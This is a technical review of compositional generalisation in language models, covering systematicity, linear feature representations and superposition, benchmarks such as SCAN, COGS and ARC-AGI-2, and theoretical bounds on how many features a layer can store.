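# Distributed feature representations and compositional generalisation in language models

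## Background: compositional generalisation and features

Compositional generalisation is the correct handling of new combinations of familiar parts. Suppose that a language model has met "black dog" and "white cat" many times in its training text, and never "black cat". If it goes on to complete sentences about a black cat sensibly, and to answer questions about the animal's colour, it has generalised compositionally. (No real model lacks black cats in its training text. The phrase stands in for the many combinations that any corpus, however large, leaves out.)

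Language models store information as patterns of numbers spread over many units, and no single unit need stand for "black" or "cat". Researchers do not yet know whether these patterns account for models' success on new combinations. A model may or may not have separate, reusable patterns for "black" and "cat", and use them when the phrase "black cat" is new. Listing the features active in a model may also be insufficient to explain its success. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of networks, often describe a model's state this way, but a list containing "black" and "cat" may omit the rule that makes them a black cat rather than a cat next to something black.

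### Compositionality and systematicity

The older term, compositionality, comes from the study of meaning. The linguist Barbara Partee formulates it as the principle that the meaning of a complex expression depends on the meanings of its parts and on how syntax combines them. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025) warn in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models* that this principle has very little content until someone specifies the parts and the ways of combining them.

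Duneau (2025), in *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*, defines compositional generalisation relative to a chosen set of basic parts and rules for combining them. Duneau calls the set of all sentences that these rules can produce from the parts in the training sentences the compositional closure. A model generalises compositionally if getting the training set right ensures that it gets the whole closure right. For example, if the rules allow a colour word to modify an animal noun, "black cat" is in the closure of a training set that contains "black dog" and "white cat". Duneau restricts the definition to fragments of language without idioms, because the meaning of an idiom like "hot dog" can't be worked out from "hot" and "dog".

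Systematicity means that a system that can process one arrangement of parts can also process related arrangements. For example, anyone who understands "John loves Mary" also understands "Mary loves John". Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn made this example famous in 1988, when they argued that human thought requires structured mental representations.

Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, distinguished three degrees of systematicity according to what the learner has already met. A *weakly* systematic learner can process new sentences if every word in them has already appeared in the same grammatical position. After training on "John loves Mary", "Jim loves John" and "Mary loves Jim", it can process "Mary loves John", because it has met Mary as a subject and John as an object. A *quasi-systematic* learner can also do this with sentences inside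 sentences. It can process "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only because Tom was the object of a simple training sentence, such as "Jane saw Tom". A *strongly* systematic learner can use a word in a position where it has never met that word. Hadley gives the example of a child at the zoo whose mother points and tells her that this is an otter. The child then remarks that this otter is chasing the other one, using "otter" as a subject for the first time.

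Some good results are less impressive in light of this distinction. Hadley applied it to a network by St. John and McClelland, which learned to work out who did what to whom from sentences with 10 nouns and 10 verbs in active and passive forms. The network trained on 1,750 of the 2,000 possible sentences and interpreted 97 per cent of the other 250 correctly. But any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences, so it would be missing from that position in the training set only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences. That is extremely unlikely with a random split, so the test showed weak systematicity at most.

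Hadley and Hayward (1995), in *Strong Semantic Systematicity from Unsupervised Connectionist Learning*, tried to build a network that met a later version of the strong standard, which also requires embedded clauses. Eight of their 12 nouns appeared in training only as subjects or only as objects. After training on about a thousand of more than a million possible sentences, the network correctly interpreted thousands of sentences with those nouns in the other position. However, Hadley and Hayward had built in sites for agent, action and patient, and special nodes for attaching a word's meaning to a site. A modern language model has no such slots and would have to learn some equivalent in training. Vegner and colleagues point out that large models are also difficult to test for strong systematicity, because researchers seldom know which words appeared in which positions in the training data.

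### Inside a language model

A language model works on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for each token that could come next. Almost all current models are transformers, in which a stack of layers transforms a list of numbers for each token in the text. The list for a given token at a given layer is called an activation vector, and each number in it is a unit. These vectors are often several thousand units long.

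At each token position, a layer computes an update and adds it to the vector it receives. Researchers call the running total of these updates and the initial vector the residual stream. What an early layer adds remains available to later layers unless another update cancels it.

The updates come from two kinds of computation, attention and the feed-forward block. Attention moves information between positions. For each token, it computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, then adds a mixture of information from those positions to the token's vector, in proportion to the weights. The vector at "cat" can therefore carry information about "black", the word before it. The feed-forward block works on each position separately and includes a non-linear step that acts roughly as a threshold, suppressing low values.

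A forward pass is one run through the model's layers, from input tokens to next-token probabilities. The number of layers limits how many sequential steps a pass can carry out, however hard the question. A model can avoid this limit by writing out its reasoning, because each token it writes becomes input to the next pass, and intermediate results can be stored in the text instead of in the activation vectors. A model may fail to combine two facts in a single pass but succeed after writing the first one down. This success is weak evidence that its activation vectors combine the facts.

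### Features, directions and the sum formula

A direction in activation space is a fixed pattern of proportions across the units. For example, unit 12 might go up a lot while unit 40 goes down a little. A feature is a property of the input that the network encodes, usually as a direction rather than as one unit. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) formally treats a feature as a function that assigns a number to each text, such as how positive its sentiment is or whether it is about dogs. The number depends only on the text, so researchers can look for the same feature in different models.

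According to the linear representation hypothesis, an activation vector is a weighted sum of feature directions:

f(x) = z₁(x)a₁ + z₂(x)a₂ + … + zₘ(x)aₘ

Here x is the text, f(x) is the activation vector, zᵢ(x) is the strength of feature i in that text, and aᵢ is the direction for feature i. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) adds a sparsity condition, which requires that only a few features have a strength above zero for any one text. The features may still far outnumber the units, which is called superposition.

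If the formula holds, a model can handle some new combinations with almost no extra learning. In a toy example with two units, the direction for "black" is (1, 0) and the direction for "cat" is (1, 1). A white dog has neither feature, so its vector is (0, 0). "Black dog" is then (1, 0) and "white cat" is (1, 1). "Black cat", which was not in the training data, is the sum of the two directions, (2, 1). Subtracting the second unit from the first shows whether the animal is black, giving 1 for the black dog, 0 for the white cat and 1 for the black cat. The second unit alone shows whether it is a cat, giving 0, 1 and 1. Both readout rules fit the familiar phrases and also give the right answer for the new one.

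The vectors used to read the features here, (1, −1) and (0, 1), which Garg and colleagues call probe vectors, differ from the vectors added to form the sum, which they call representation vectors. They draw a similar arrangement for the features "cat" and "happy". The two representation vectors need not be at right angles, but the probe for each feature must be at right angles, or nearly so, to the representation vector of every other feature. With many features and few units, such probes may not exist, so a model could store its features as a sum even if no linear rule could read them all back.

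A plain sum also doesn't record which features belong together. If one vector represents "a black dog and a white cat" as the sum of black, dog, white and cat, it is identical to the vector for "a white dog and a black cat". A model could avoid the confusion by having a direction for each pair, "blackdog" and "whitecat", but neither direction would represent a black cat. Peng and colleagues illustrate the problem with an invented word, "sidewalktree", for someone who sees a tree beside a sidewalk every day. The word saves effort until the person sees a tree alone and has to call it a "nosidewalk" "sidewalktree". Features therefore have to be separate to recombine, and the model then needs a further record, which researchers call binding, of which colour goes with which animal.

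*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form of the hypothesis, in which every feature that a network uses is a linear direction, from a weak form, in which some are. The strong form has counterexamples. Engels and colleagues, for instance, found that the language models GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B represent the days of the week in a circle. The weak form has plenty of supporting cases, including sentiment and the location of places, but it is almost impossible to refute because any feature that turns out not to be linear can be treated as an exception. Lee and colleagues propose stating the hypothesis for one model, one location inside it, one feature and one dataset at a time. This is surely better, but it makes the hypothesis much less convenient, because finding a direction for sentiment in the middle of one model does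 not justify assuming that another model has a direction for "black".

Researchers find and test features with three main tools. One is the linear probe, a linear classifier trained to predict a property from activation vectors. High accuracy on inputs not used in training shows that a linear rule can recover the property, but accuracy depends heavily on which property the probe is trained to predict. When Nanda and colleagues probed a model trained on records of the board game Othello, probes for black and white stones reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my stone" and "your stone" reached 99 per cent.

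A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list. Researchers don't need to choose a property in advance; they interpret a direction afterwards by looking at the texts that activate it. Peng and colleagues defend the method but grant that the learned features vary with the autoencoder's size and even with the random seed.

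An intervention is a deliberate change to an activation vector, made to see how the output changes. When Templeton and colleagues increased the activation of a Golden Gate Bridge feature in Claude 3 Sonnet, the model's text shifted towards the topic of the bridge. Lee and colleagues stress that this kind of evidence differs from a probe's. A probe can show that a representation has formed, but showing that the later computation uses it requires something like an intervention.

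### Behaviour and internal structure

Vegner and colleagues distinguish behavioural systematicity, which concerns what a model gets right, from representational systematicity, which concerns how its internal states are built. They object that researchers keep measuring behaviour while claiming to answer Fodor and Pylyshyn, whose argument was about representations.

A good score on a task does not show that a model has learned the structure behind it, because the task may have a solution that its designers missed. Vegner and colleagues describe animal psychology experiments that tested reasoning about "same" and "different". An animal saw a pair of items and had to pick another pair that stood in the same relation. Some animals solved the task by responding to how varied the items were as a set, without reasoning about relations. Vafa and colleagues found a similar problem in a transformer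 they trained on taxi journeys in Manhattan. It predicted the next turn extremely well, but the street map implicit in its predictions contained impossible roads, and the share of valid journeys fell sharply when the experimenters forced it off its chosen route.

Structured representations do not guarantee good scores either. Kobayashi and colleagues trained a transformer on a task that required recombining a set of hidden variables. They could decode the variables from its activations, but the model still failed on tasks outside its training distribution. It succeeded only when they added a second network that took the decoded variables explicitly as input, which suggests that the original model encoded the variables but did not use them. A model that fails a behavioural test may therefore lack systematic representations, or it may have them and not use them to produce its output. It is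 hard to distinguish these cases with more behavioural tests, so researchers need to examine the activations.

With strong enough assumptions, structure can be inferred from behaviour. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026), in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, study networks that turn an image into a vector, which a linear readout then classifies. They assume that a readout trained by gradient descent on any permitted subset of combinations classifies every combination correctly, and that readouts trained on different subsets give the same probabilities. For concepts with two values each, they prove that every image vector must then be a sum of one component per concept, and that the change in the vector from switching one concept's value must be at right angles to the change from switching another's. One kind of permitted subset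 has the same structure as the toy example; it contains a white dog, an item that differs from it only in colour, and an item that differs from it only in animal.

The toy vectors would fail this test because (1, 0) and (1, 1) are not at right angles. Hand-picked probes can still work on such vectors, but Uselis and colleagues require readouts that come from ordinary training and agree with one another. In vision models (the CLIP, SigLIP and DINO families), they found only part of the predicted structure, and more of it where generalisation to unseen combinations was better. A benchmark score for a language model is far from meeting their premises, because it covers only a sample of combinations and usually a single training run, and the model produces its answer through many non-linear layers.

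## Tests of compositional generalisation and how models score

To test for compositional generalisation, researchers usually write a small artificial language in which a known grammar fixes the correct output for every sentence. They include every word and every rule in the training set but hold back some combinations for the test. As a control, they test the model on new sentences drawn at random from the same distribution as the training set. A model that does well on the control but badly on the held-out combinations has learned something narrower than the grammar.

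### SCAN

Lake and Baroni (2017) introduced SCAN, the best-known test of compositional generalisation, in *Generalization without Systematicity*. SCAN pairs commands in simplified English with sequences of actions. It has 13 input words, 6 actions and 20,910 possible commands.

One command is "jump opposite left after walk around left". The word "after" puts the second half first, so the output begins with the actions for "walk around left". "Around left" means turning left before each of four repetitions of the action, which makes a full turn, so "walk around left" becomes LTURN WALK four times. "Opposite left" means turning left twice, to face backwards, before acting, so "jump opposite left" becomes LTURN LTURN JUMP. The full output is LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN WALK LTURN LTURN JUMP. Anyone who can work this out can also do it with "run" in place of "jump".

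Lake and Baroni trained recurrent networks, the usual design before transformers, which read a sentence one word at a time and update a vector representing the words so far. When trained on a random 80 per cent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 per cent of the rest right. Training on 4 per cent of the commands gave about 93 per cent accuracy. But a random split requires little generalisation. Even when training covered 2 per cent of the commands, it included every test command that lacked "and" or "after", about eight times each on average.

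Scores fell sharply when Lake and Baroni deliberately chose how the test commands would differ from the training commands. In one experiment, they trained networks on commands that need up to 22 actions and tested them on commands that need 24 to 48. The best network scored 20.8 per cent. Forcing that network to produce the right number of actions raised its score to 60.2 per cent, so stopping too early was part of the problem. In another experiment, the training data included "jump" only as a one-word command, but included all the combinations of "walk", "run" and "look". The best score on combinations with "jump" was 1.2 per cent.

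Holding out "turn left" in the same way reduced accuracy far less, and the best network scored 90.3 per cent. Lake and Baroni attribute the difference to the outputs. The action LTURN appears constantly in training, because commands such as "walk left" require it, but JUMP appears only as the answer to "jump". The network's vectors fit this explanation. The closest command to "run" was "look", with a cosine of 0.73 (1 means that two vectors point the same way, and 0 that they are at right angles). The closest command to "jump" had a cosine of only 0.15. A network is unlikely to treat "jump" and "run" alike if their vectors point in very different directions, and later researchers have tried to predict SCAN errors from such angles.

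Even on "turn left", where the network did well, its errors were peculiar. In a typical run, all 45 were on commands that joined "turn left" or "turn left thrice" to something else. The network could carry out "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left". It's hard to imagine a person who understood the words making that mistake. A learner that had the rule would not need dozens of examples of "jump", but the network improved only gradually as Lake and Baroni added them. With 8 different "jump" combinations in training, it got 38.3 per cent of the others right, and with 32 it got 88.4 per cent.

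*Compositionality decomposed* (2019) describes two later studies. Loula and colleagues tried a milder test, in which the network had to rearrange familiar words into new phrases such as "jump around right", and still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Dessì and Baroni found that convolutional networks, another older design, did better than recurrent ones but made unsystematic errors. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) objected that SCAN doesn't necessarily test for strong generalisation. Vegner and colleagues take this paper to show that simple modelling tricks can produce good SCAN scores without any structured representation.

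### COGS and CFQ

Kim and Linzen (2020), in *COGS*, moved the test closer to ordinary English. The model has to translate a sentence into a logical form, a formula that states who did what to whom. For "A hedgehog ate the cake", the formula is:

*cake(x₄); hedgehog(x₁) AND eat.agent(x₂, x₁) AND eat.theme(x₂, x₄)

Each number is a word's position in the sentence, counting from zero, and the asterisk marks "the" rather than "a". The formula represents an eating event, with a hedgehog as the eater and the cake as the thing eaten.

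The training set has 24,155 examples with systematic gaps, and the generalisation set has 1,000 sentences for each of 21 kinds of gap. For example, "hedgehog" appears in training only as a subject, and the model has to interpret "The baby liked the hedgehog". Phrases like "the cake on the plate" appear in training only as objects, and the model has to interpret "The cake on the table burned". Clauses are nested two levels deep in training and between 3 and 12 levels deep in the generalisation set. Kim and Linzen trained small transformers and recurrent networks from scratch. The models scored 96 to 99 per cent on ordinary test sentences and 16 to 35 per cent on the generalisation set, where accuracy varied by 6 to 8 points between runs that differed only in random seed.

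New structures were harder for models than familiar words in new places. *Compositional Generalization Requires Compositional Parsers* (2022) explains that when a familiar word appears in a new place, the formula for the sentence has a shape the model has already produced many times, so the model only has to fill in a fixed template. It has no such template for a sentence with a new structure, such as "The cake on the table burned".

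However, some of the difficulty came from how the formulas were written. *ReCOGS* (2023) identified three incidental details of the output format that strongly affect scores. According to Vegner and colleagues, one fault was that the numbering of the x's was tied to grammatical position in the training sentences. The revised benchmark expressed the same meanings in a different notation, and the same models did much better on new structures. A low COGS score may therefore reflect difficulty with the notation more than difficulty with meaning.

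CFQ doesn't depend on a researcher choosing which words to hold out. In *Measuring Compositional Generalization*, Keysers and colleagues (2020) generated questions, many about films and their makers, and asked models to translate them into database queries. They then searched for splits in which individual words and rules were about equally frequent in training and test, but the combinations of them differed as much as possible. For example, a model might train on "Who directed film A?" and "Did person B produce film C?", then be tested on "Did person B direct film A?" Three kinds of network scored above 95 per cent on random splits but averaged below 20 per cent on these.

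Later models did much better on these tests, sometimes because of simple changes. Csordás, Irie and Schmidhuber (2021), in *The Devil is in the Detail*, raised a transformer's COGS score from 35 to 81 per cent by changing settings such as how long training continued and how the model encoded word positions. This makes it difficult to attribute the original scores to limits of the architecture.

The benchmarks also differ in how much systematicity they require. Vegner and colleagues graded several on Hadley's scale. They suspect that SCAN's random split needs only weak systematicity, because nearly every word has already appeared in nearly every position. SCAN's longer commands need at least quasi-systematicity, and its "jump" test is meant to test strong systematicity, but without nested structures. They class all the COGS gaps as strong, so Hadley's top grade covers both easy template-filling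 cases and hard structural ones. Because an average COGS score mixes the two, it may hide a complete failure on the structural cases.

### Learning from a stream of grammars

Lake and Baroni returned to the problem in *Human-like Systematic Generalization through a Meta-learning Neural Network* (*Nature*, 2023). They thought a standard network might learn to compose if it had to practise composing, so they trained a small transformer on many tiny languages. For each language, it received a few examples that paired phrases made of invented words, such as "dax", with rows of coloured circles. It then had to interpret new phrases. "Dax" might stand for a red circle in one language and for an instruction to repeat something in the next, so the network could succeed only by working out the words and rules from the examples. Training a network to learn new tasks in this way is called meta-learning.

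Lake and Baroni gave 25 people the same kind of problem. About 81 per cent of the people's answers followed the grammar, compared with about 82 per cent of the network's. The network also made some of the same errors, such as turning each word into one circle and ignoring the rules. Lake and Baroni had put errors of these kinds into the training data, which makes the resemblance less surprising.

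They trained further networks for SCAN and COGS, shuffling the meanings of words during training. These networks had error rates below 1 per cent on tests of familiar words, including "jump", in new combinations. They got everything wrong on SCAN's longer outputs and on the new sentence structures in COGS, which required kinds of generalisation that the training had not covered.

Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, defend neural networks against such objections by comparing them with people, who also use shortcuts and fail on long inputs, such as sentences with several clauses nested in the middle. Perhaps some network failures are also failures of memory rather than composition. This defence is reasonable for a command that needs 48 actions, but it does not explain failures on "The cake on the table burned", a six-word sentence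 that English speakers understand easily.

Griffiths and colleagues are also more optimistic about large language models, partly because they see a kind of meta-learning in ordinary pretraining. A model that learns to predict text also learns to pick up new tasks from examples in its prompt, which is roughly what the small transformer had to do with each new language. They think the gap between networks and people remains but is "smaller than ever before". As one sign of the gap, they mention that a misspelling or a change in capitalisation can lead a model to give an unsafe answer that it would otherwise refuse to give.

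### What a pretrained model has already met

COGS holds out "hedgehog" as an object, but a model pretrained on the web has already been trained on many sentences in which somebody sees, feeds or picks up a hedgehog. Kim, Linzen and Smolensky (2022), in *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models*, measured the effect of this exposure on T5, a pretrained transformer from Google. They replaced the held-out words in COGS with invented strings of letters in one version, and with new tokens whose vectors had not been pretrained in another. T5's score fell in both versions, and it fell further with the new tokens. More pretraining data made the drop larger.

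They concluded that earlier scores for pretrained models were too high. That seems right, though lost exposure may not explain the whole drop. A token with an untrained vector is also an unfamiliar kind of input, so a model could do badly on it even if it composed well.

Exposure to the output format also affects scores. Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2025) varied the amount of computer code in pretraining data, then fine-tuned the models on COGS, on a variant of it, and on turning English sentences into the passive. More code improved compositional generalisation on tasks with formal output, such as COGS, but harmed performance on some other language tasks. Programs, like COGS formulas, have brackets, arguments and repeated variable names, so a model could improve on COGS because it writes formulas better, with no change in how it handles "hedgehog".

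Because the training data of large models is seldom open to inspection, Vegner and colleagues suggest limiting claims of strong systematicity to models that researchers train themselves. Older models with available training data can be checked directly. Griffiths and colleagues report that about 67 per cent of the sentences GPT-2 generates have a syntactic structure found in no sentence of its training set. This shows that the model produces new structures, but not that it would interpret every new structure correctly.

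### Training and prompting current models to compose

Invented material avoids part of the exposure problem. *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* tests whether models can predict the output of synthetic functions that transform strings of characters. A model that has learned two functions separately may still fail to apply one to the output of the other. Models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its own successful attempts, learned to compose functions as long as the training problems required composition.

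Researchers disagree about which stage of training produces compositional generalisation. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* argues that reinforcement learning helps a model combine familiar reasoning steps in unfamiliar ways, while supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce worked examples, often leaves it dependent on those examples. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, report the opposite. They had Qwen3 models of three sizes and Llama-3.1-8B write programs from a fixed set of grid operations. A handful of fine-tuning examples with no shortcut to the answer taught the models to compose, but ten times as many examples that allowed shortcuts did not. Reinforcement learning preserved the ability but did not extend it to deeper combinations.

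The disagreement is smaller than it seems, because in both Ma and Anand's experiments and the string-function experiments, models learn to compose when the training problems can't be solved any other way. Seeing the parts is not enough, just as seeing "jump" alone was not enough in SCAN. This weakens the case for expecting models to recombine whatever they have learned separately.

Written-out reasoning can help a great deal, depending on its form. In *Least-to-Most Prompting Enables Complex Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Zhou and colleagues (2023) tested code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model from the GPT-3 family, on SCAN's longer commands. The model scored 16 per cent when the prompt showed it how to reason step by step. It scored at least 99 per cent, with only 14 examples and no further training, when the prompts had it break each command into shorter ones, solve those in turn and build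 on the answers. SCAN had been public for years, but the 16 per cent score makes it unlikely that the model had simply memorised the answers. The large gain came from splitting the problem into pieces the model could already handle, and part of the credit belongs to the prompt's designers, who supplied the method of splitting.

### ARC-AGI-2 and the case that models still compose poorly

Language models have improved sharply on ARC-AGI-2, a prominent test of reasoning with new rules. Each puzzle shows a few grids of coloured cells before and after a transformation, and the solver has to infer the rule and apply it to another grid. ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reported scores of 3.0 per cent for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026.

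A score like that makes it hard to argue that these systems can't combine ideas in new ways, but nobody can say how new the combinations were. Vegner and colleagues thought the original ARC puzzles might test strong compositionality, since a puzzle can use a familiar concept in an unfamiliar way. They declined to grade the puzzles because there is no systematic description of how they were built. ARC-AGI-2 has the same problem. Keeping the test puzzles secret stops a model from memorising answers, but it doesn't show which parts and pairings the model practised on other puzzles.

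*Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab, 2026) describes language models as still unreliable at solving unseen problems by composing familiar ones. In an earlier post, *A Mini Exercise on the Mismanaged Geniuses Hypothesis (RLMs on LongCoT)*, Zhang and Khattab argued that people underestimate language models because they use them badly. Their remedy is a better harness, the program around a model that decides what text each call to the model receives.

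The Recursive Language Model is a harness that keeps a long document outside the prompt. The model writes code that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh call of a language model, and combines the answers. If the task is to count the questions of a certain type in a long list, each call labels a few questions and the code counts the labels. A list eight times as long requires more calls, but each call is as easy as before.

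Zhang and colleagues trained a mid-sized open model, Qwen3-30B, by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks, then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. With a recursive harness, the model's rewards on the long versions rose along with its rewards in training. Without a harness, it often earned higher rewards in training, but its rewards on the long versions lagged behind. The same pattern appeared when the subject matter changed but the method did not, for example from finding similar writing styles to finding similar mathematics problems. Training on these short tasks raised the average score on eight harder benchmarks by 7 points for this model, but by only 2.4 points for a stronger one.

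Zhang and colleagues' most telling experiment is a chain of four tasks, where each correct answer unlocks the next task. A model they had trained solved the individual tasks 97.5 per cent of the time. If the tasks didn't affect one another, it should complete about 90 per cent of the chains (0.975⁴), and more than that given a second attempt at each task. It completed 55.2 per cent. They had chosen the tasks because this model did well on them, so 97.5 per cent probably overstates its accuracy slightly, but hardly by enough to explain the gap. When told to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself, the model completed 47.2 per cent of the chains. After being trained to do so, it completed 77.5 per cent.

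This is a very weak form of composition, since the four tasks are unrelated. The model seems to do worse because its prompt contains a long, unfamiliar history. In the length experiments, too, the new problems are mostly just longer, and some run to millions of tokens, more than the model was built to handle. The results are good evidence that mid-sized models do badly on long tasks on their own, but much weaker evidence about frontier models. The length experiments include only one frontier model, GPT-6 Astra, and test it only with the recursive harness. Zhang and colleagues rely on earlier studies for their general claim about language models.

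GPT-5.6 Sol's result is therefore compatible with theirs, because a model may be excellent at finding a new rule for a small grid and still fail when applying a familiar method to four million tokens.

### From scores to representations

Neither result shows what code the model uses internally. With a recursive harness, much of the combining happens in a readable program, and the individual calls may need no new combinations. Zhang and colleagues explicitly study composition in the text, not in the network. A reasoning model that writes pages before solving a grid puzzle has likewise done some of its combining in the text. In *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?*, Khandelwal and Pavlick (2025) call it an open question whether models that solve compositional tasks do so by compositional mechanisms, and study it using two-hop questions, which require chaining two facts.

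Vegner and colleagues cite work by Sun and colleagues in which benchmarks that were all supposed to measure compositional generalisation ranked the same modelling approaches differently.

Some researchers have begun to compare test scores with measurements of models' representations. *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization* (2025) found that larger networks trained on more data succeed on new combinations if training covers enough of the possible tasks. It also found that when they succeed, a linear rule can recover the parts of the task from their activations. In *Circuit explained*, Tang, Lake and Jazayeri describe the mechanisms of composition as "poorly understood" and trace how one compact transformer composes.

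*Representational Homomorphism Predicts and Improves Compositional Generalization In Transformer Language Model* (2026) measures how far a model's internal vectors depart from combining in the same way as the expressions they represent. Accuracy on new combinations rose when the experimenters penalised this departure for modifiers during training. The evidence is statistically modest (p = 0.023), but it comes from changing the representations and measuring the effect on accuracy, which a benchmark alone cannot do. This makes it more useful than a correlation between orderly representations and good scores, which could arise without the first causing the second.

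## Kinds of distributed code and the combinations they allow

Whether a readout can handle a new combination depends partly on the code, or how a network's units represent familiar combinations. *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023) compares several codes using an example that Thorpe devised in 1989 to discuss codes in neuroscience. In the example, four colours (red, green, blue and black) and four shapes (circle, square, triangle and star) make 16 coloured shapes. Each unit is either on (1) or off (0).

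### Three codes for 16 coloured shapes

Suppose a model must represent four shapes, each in four colours. A local code uses 16 units, one for each coloured shape, and only one is on at a time. A compositional code uses 8 units, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a green square turns on the green unit and the square unit. A dense code needs only 4 units, because they have 2⁴ = 16 on-off patterns, one for each coloured shape. A green square might be 0110 and a green circle 1011, with nothing in common that marks them as green.

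We can train a linear readout, which multiplies each unit's activation by a weight and adds up the results, to output 1 for green shapes and 0 for all others. We leave the green square out of training, then test the readout on it.

With the local code, the readout can't learn the answer because the green-square unit is off in every training example, so training never adjusts its weight. A linear rule for green still exists, which is to give all four green units a weight of 1, and a probe trained on all 16 coloured shapes would learn it. Olah points out that such a probe would succeed even though the code doesn't seem to have a feature for the colour.

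With the compositional code, the readout gets the green square right. Its output for any coloured shape is a colour weight plus a shape weight, so its outputs must satisfy this equation:

output(green square) = output(green circle) + output(red square) − output(red circle)

The weights for red and circle cancel on the right, leaving those for green and square. If the readout fits its training examples exactly, the right side is 1 + 0 − 0, so the readout outputs 1 for the green square. The equation holds whenever the vector for a coloured shape is the sum of a colour vector and a shape vector, even if both are spread over many units and no colour has a unit of its own.

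With the dense code, the readout will output something for the green square, because every unit has been on at some point in training. But its output depends on which other patterns resemble 0110, and that resemblance has nothing to do with colour. Usually no linear rule for green exists. There are 1,820 ways to choose four of the 16 patterns for the green shapes, and a weighted sum with a cut-off can separate those four from the rest in only 88 of them, about 5 per cent. Using two units for colour and two for shape allows this separation, but that amounts to a compositional code in a smaller space.

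However, the compositional code can't do some things that a local code can. Suppose that a later unit should respond to black circles and red triangles, but not to black triangles or red circles. This is easy with a local code, because the unit can give each coloured shape its own weight. It is impossible with the compositional code, because the outputs for the two wanted shapes must add up to the same total as the outputs for the two unwanted ones, so the first two can't both be above a cut-off while the other two are below it. A local code can also distinguish a red circle and a blue square shown together from a red square and a blue circle, whereas the compositional code turns on the same four units for both pairs.

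### Composition and superposition compete for space

Olah argues that the compositional and dense codes are distributed in different ways, so a single scale from local to distributed does not capture the difference between them. The compositional code represents an object by combining features. The dense code uses superposition to represent 16 features in 4 units. Its features are whole coloured shapes, as in the local code, whereas the compositional code has separate features for colours and shapes.

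His argument that the two strategies compete rests on counting patterns. Ten on-off units have 2¹⁰ = 1,024 patterns. If features can occur in any combination, ten features have 1,024 combinations and use up all the patterns. If only one feature is present at a time, each needs one pattern, so the same ten units can store about a thousand features, though reading them back takes a non-linear step. Ten units therefore can't store a thousand features that also combine freely.

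People often credit distributed representations with both generalising to new cases and storing more features than there are units. Olah argues that the generalisation comes from composition and the extra storage from superposition, and that more of one means less of the other. His note is informal, and he says others may have made the distinction before him. The counting argument is hard to dispute for on-off units, but real units take a range of values, so their limit depends on how much error the later layers can tolerate.

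Composition and superposition can coexist because features rarely combine freely. The eight units of the compositional code can form 256 patterns, but the coloured shapes use only 16 of them, since no shape is both red and green. The unused patterns leave room for more features. Thorpe's fourth code uses this room by giving the colours overlapping patterns on one group of units and the shapes overlapping patterns on another. Units A and B together might stand for green, and units D and E for square. A green square is still the sum of a green pattern and a square pattern, so the equation above applies.

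Olah's general condition is sparsity, which Peng and colleagues also require. Text seems to meet this condition because any one passage mentions only a few of the things a text could be about.

### How many features fit in a layer

The mathematics behind this is compressed sensing, which studies when a long list of numbers, nearly all zero, can be recovered from a much shorter list of measurements. In a language model, the long list would be the strengths of all the features, and the short list would be the activation vector.

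Suppose two units store three features in the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and only one feature is active at a time. The vector (1, 1) could mean that the third feature is active with strength 1, or that the first two both are, so the method used to read the features matters. A standard method, ℓ₁ minimisation, chooses the explanation with the smallest total strength. Here it correctly chooses the third feature alone, and it also works for the other two features.

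A linear probe for the first feature should output 1 for (1, 0) and 0 for both (0, 1) and (1, 1). No linear probe can do this, because (1, 1) is the sum of the other two directions, so its output must be the sum of theirs, which is 1 instead of 0. The best linear probe is wrong by a third on each of the three directions.

Garg and colleagues work out how much this restriction costs. Let m be the number of features, k the largest number active at once, and d the number of units. All three bounds leave out constant factors, and the last two assume a fixed limit on the error:

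- With non-linear reading, k log(m/k) units are enough. This is the classical result.
- With linear reading, k² log m units are enough.
- With linear reading, at least (k²/log k) log(m/k) units are necessary.

The last two bounds are the paper's own results, and they nearly match. The total number of features has little effect on any of the bounds because it appears only inside a logarithm. The number of features active at once has a large effect if the features are read out linearly.

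The number of units needed grows roughly with the square of the number of active features, k, because of interference, the error that other active features add to a probe's output. If each of k active features can add error, each contribution has to be smaller than 1/k of the probe's error tolerance. With d units, randomly chosen directions overlap by roughly 1/√d, so making the overlap k times smaller requires about k² times as many units.

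By the formula in their proof, about 22,000 units would be enough to store a million features in random directions and read each with an error below one half, if feature strengths lie between −1 and 1 and ten features are active at once. Storing a billion features under the same conditions would take about 33,000 units, while storing a million with 20 active at once would take about 88,000. These figures come from a simple construction, so a better arrangement might need fewer units.

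A model's next layer applies a threshold as well as a linear readout. In the two-unit example, a threshold at one half would fix the probe, which outputs 2/3 for its own feature and at most 1/3 for the others. In general, though, Garg and colleagues prove that such a threshold doesn't much reduce the number of units needed, because the lower bound still applies when probes only have to detect whether a feature is present.

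The bounds cover every set of up to k features, including sets whose features have never occurred together, so a layer that meets them can represent and read new combinations as easily as familiar ones. A real model may not need such a strong guarantee, since many combinations never come up.

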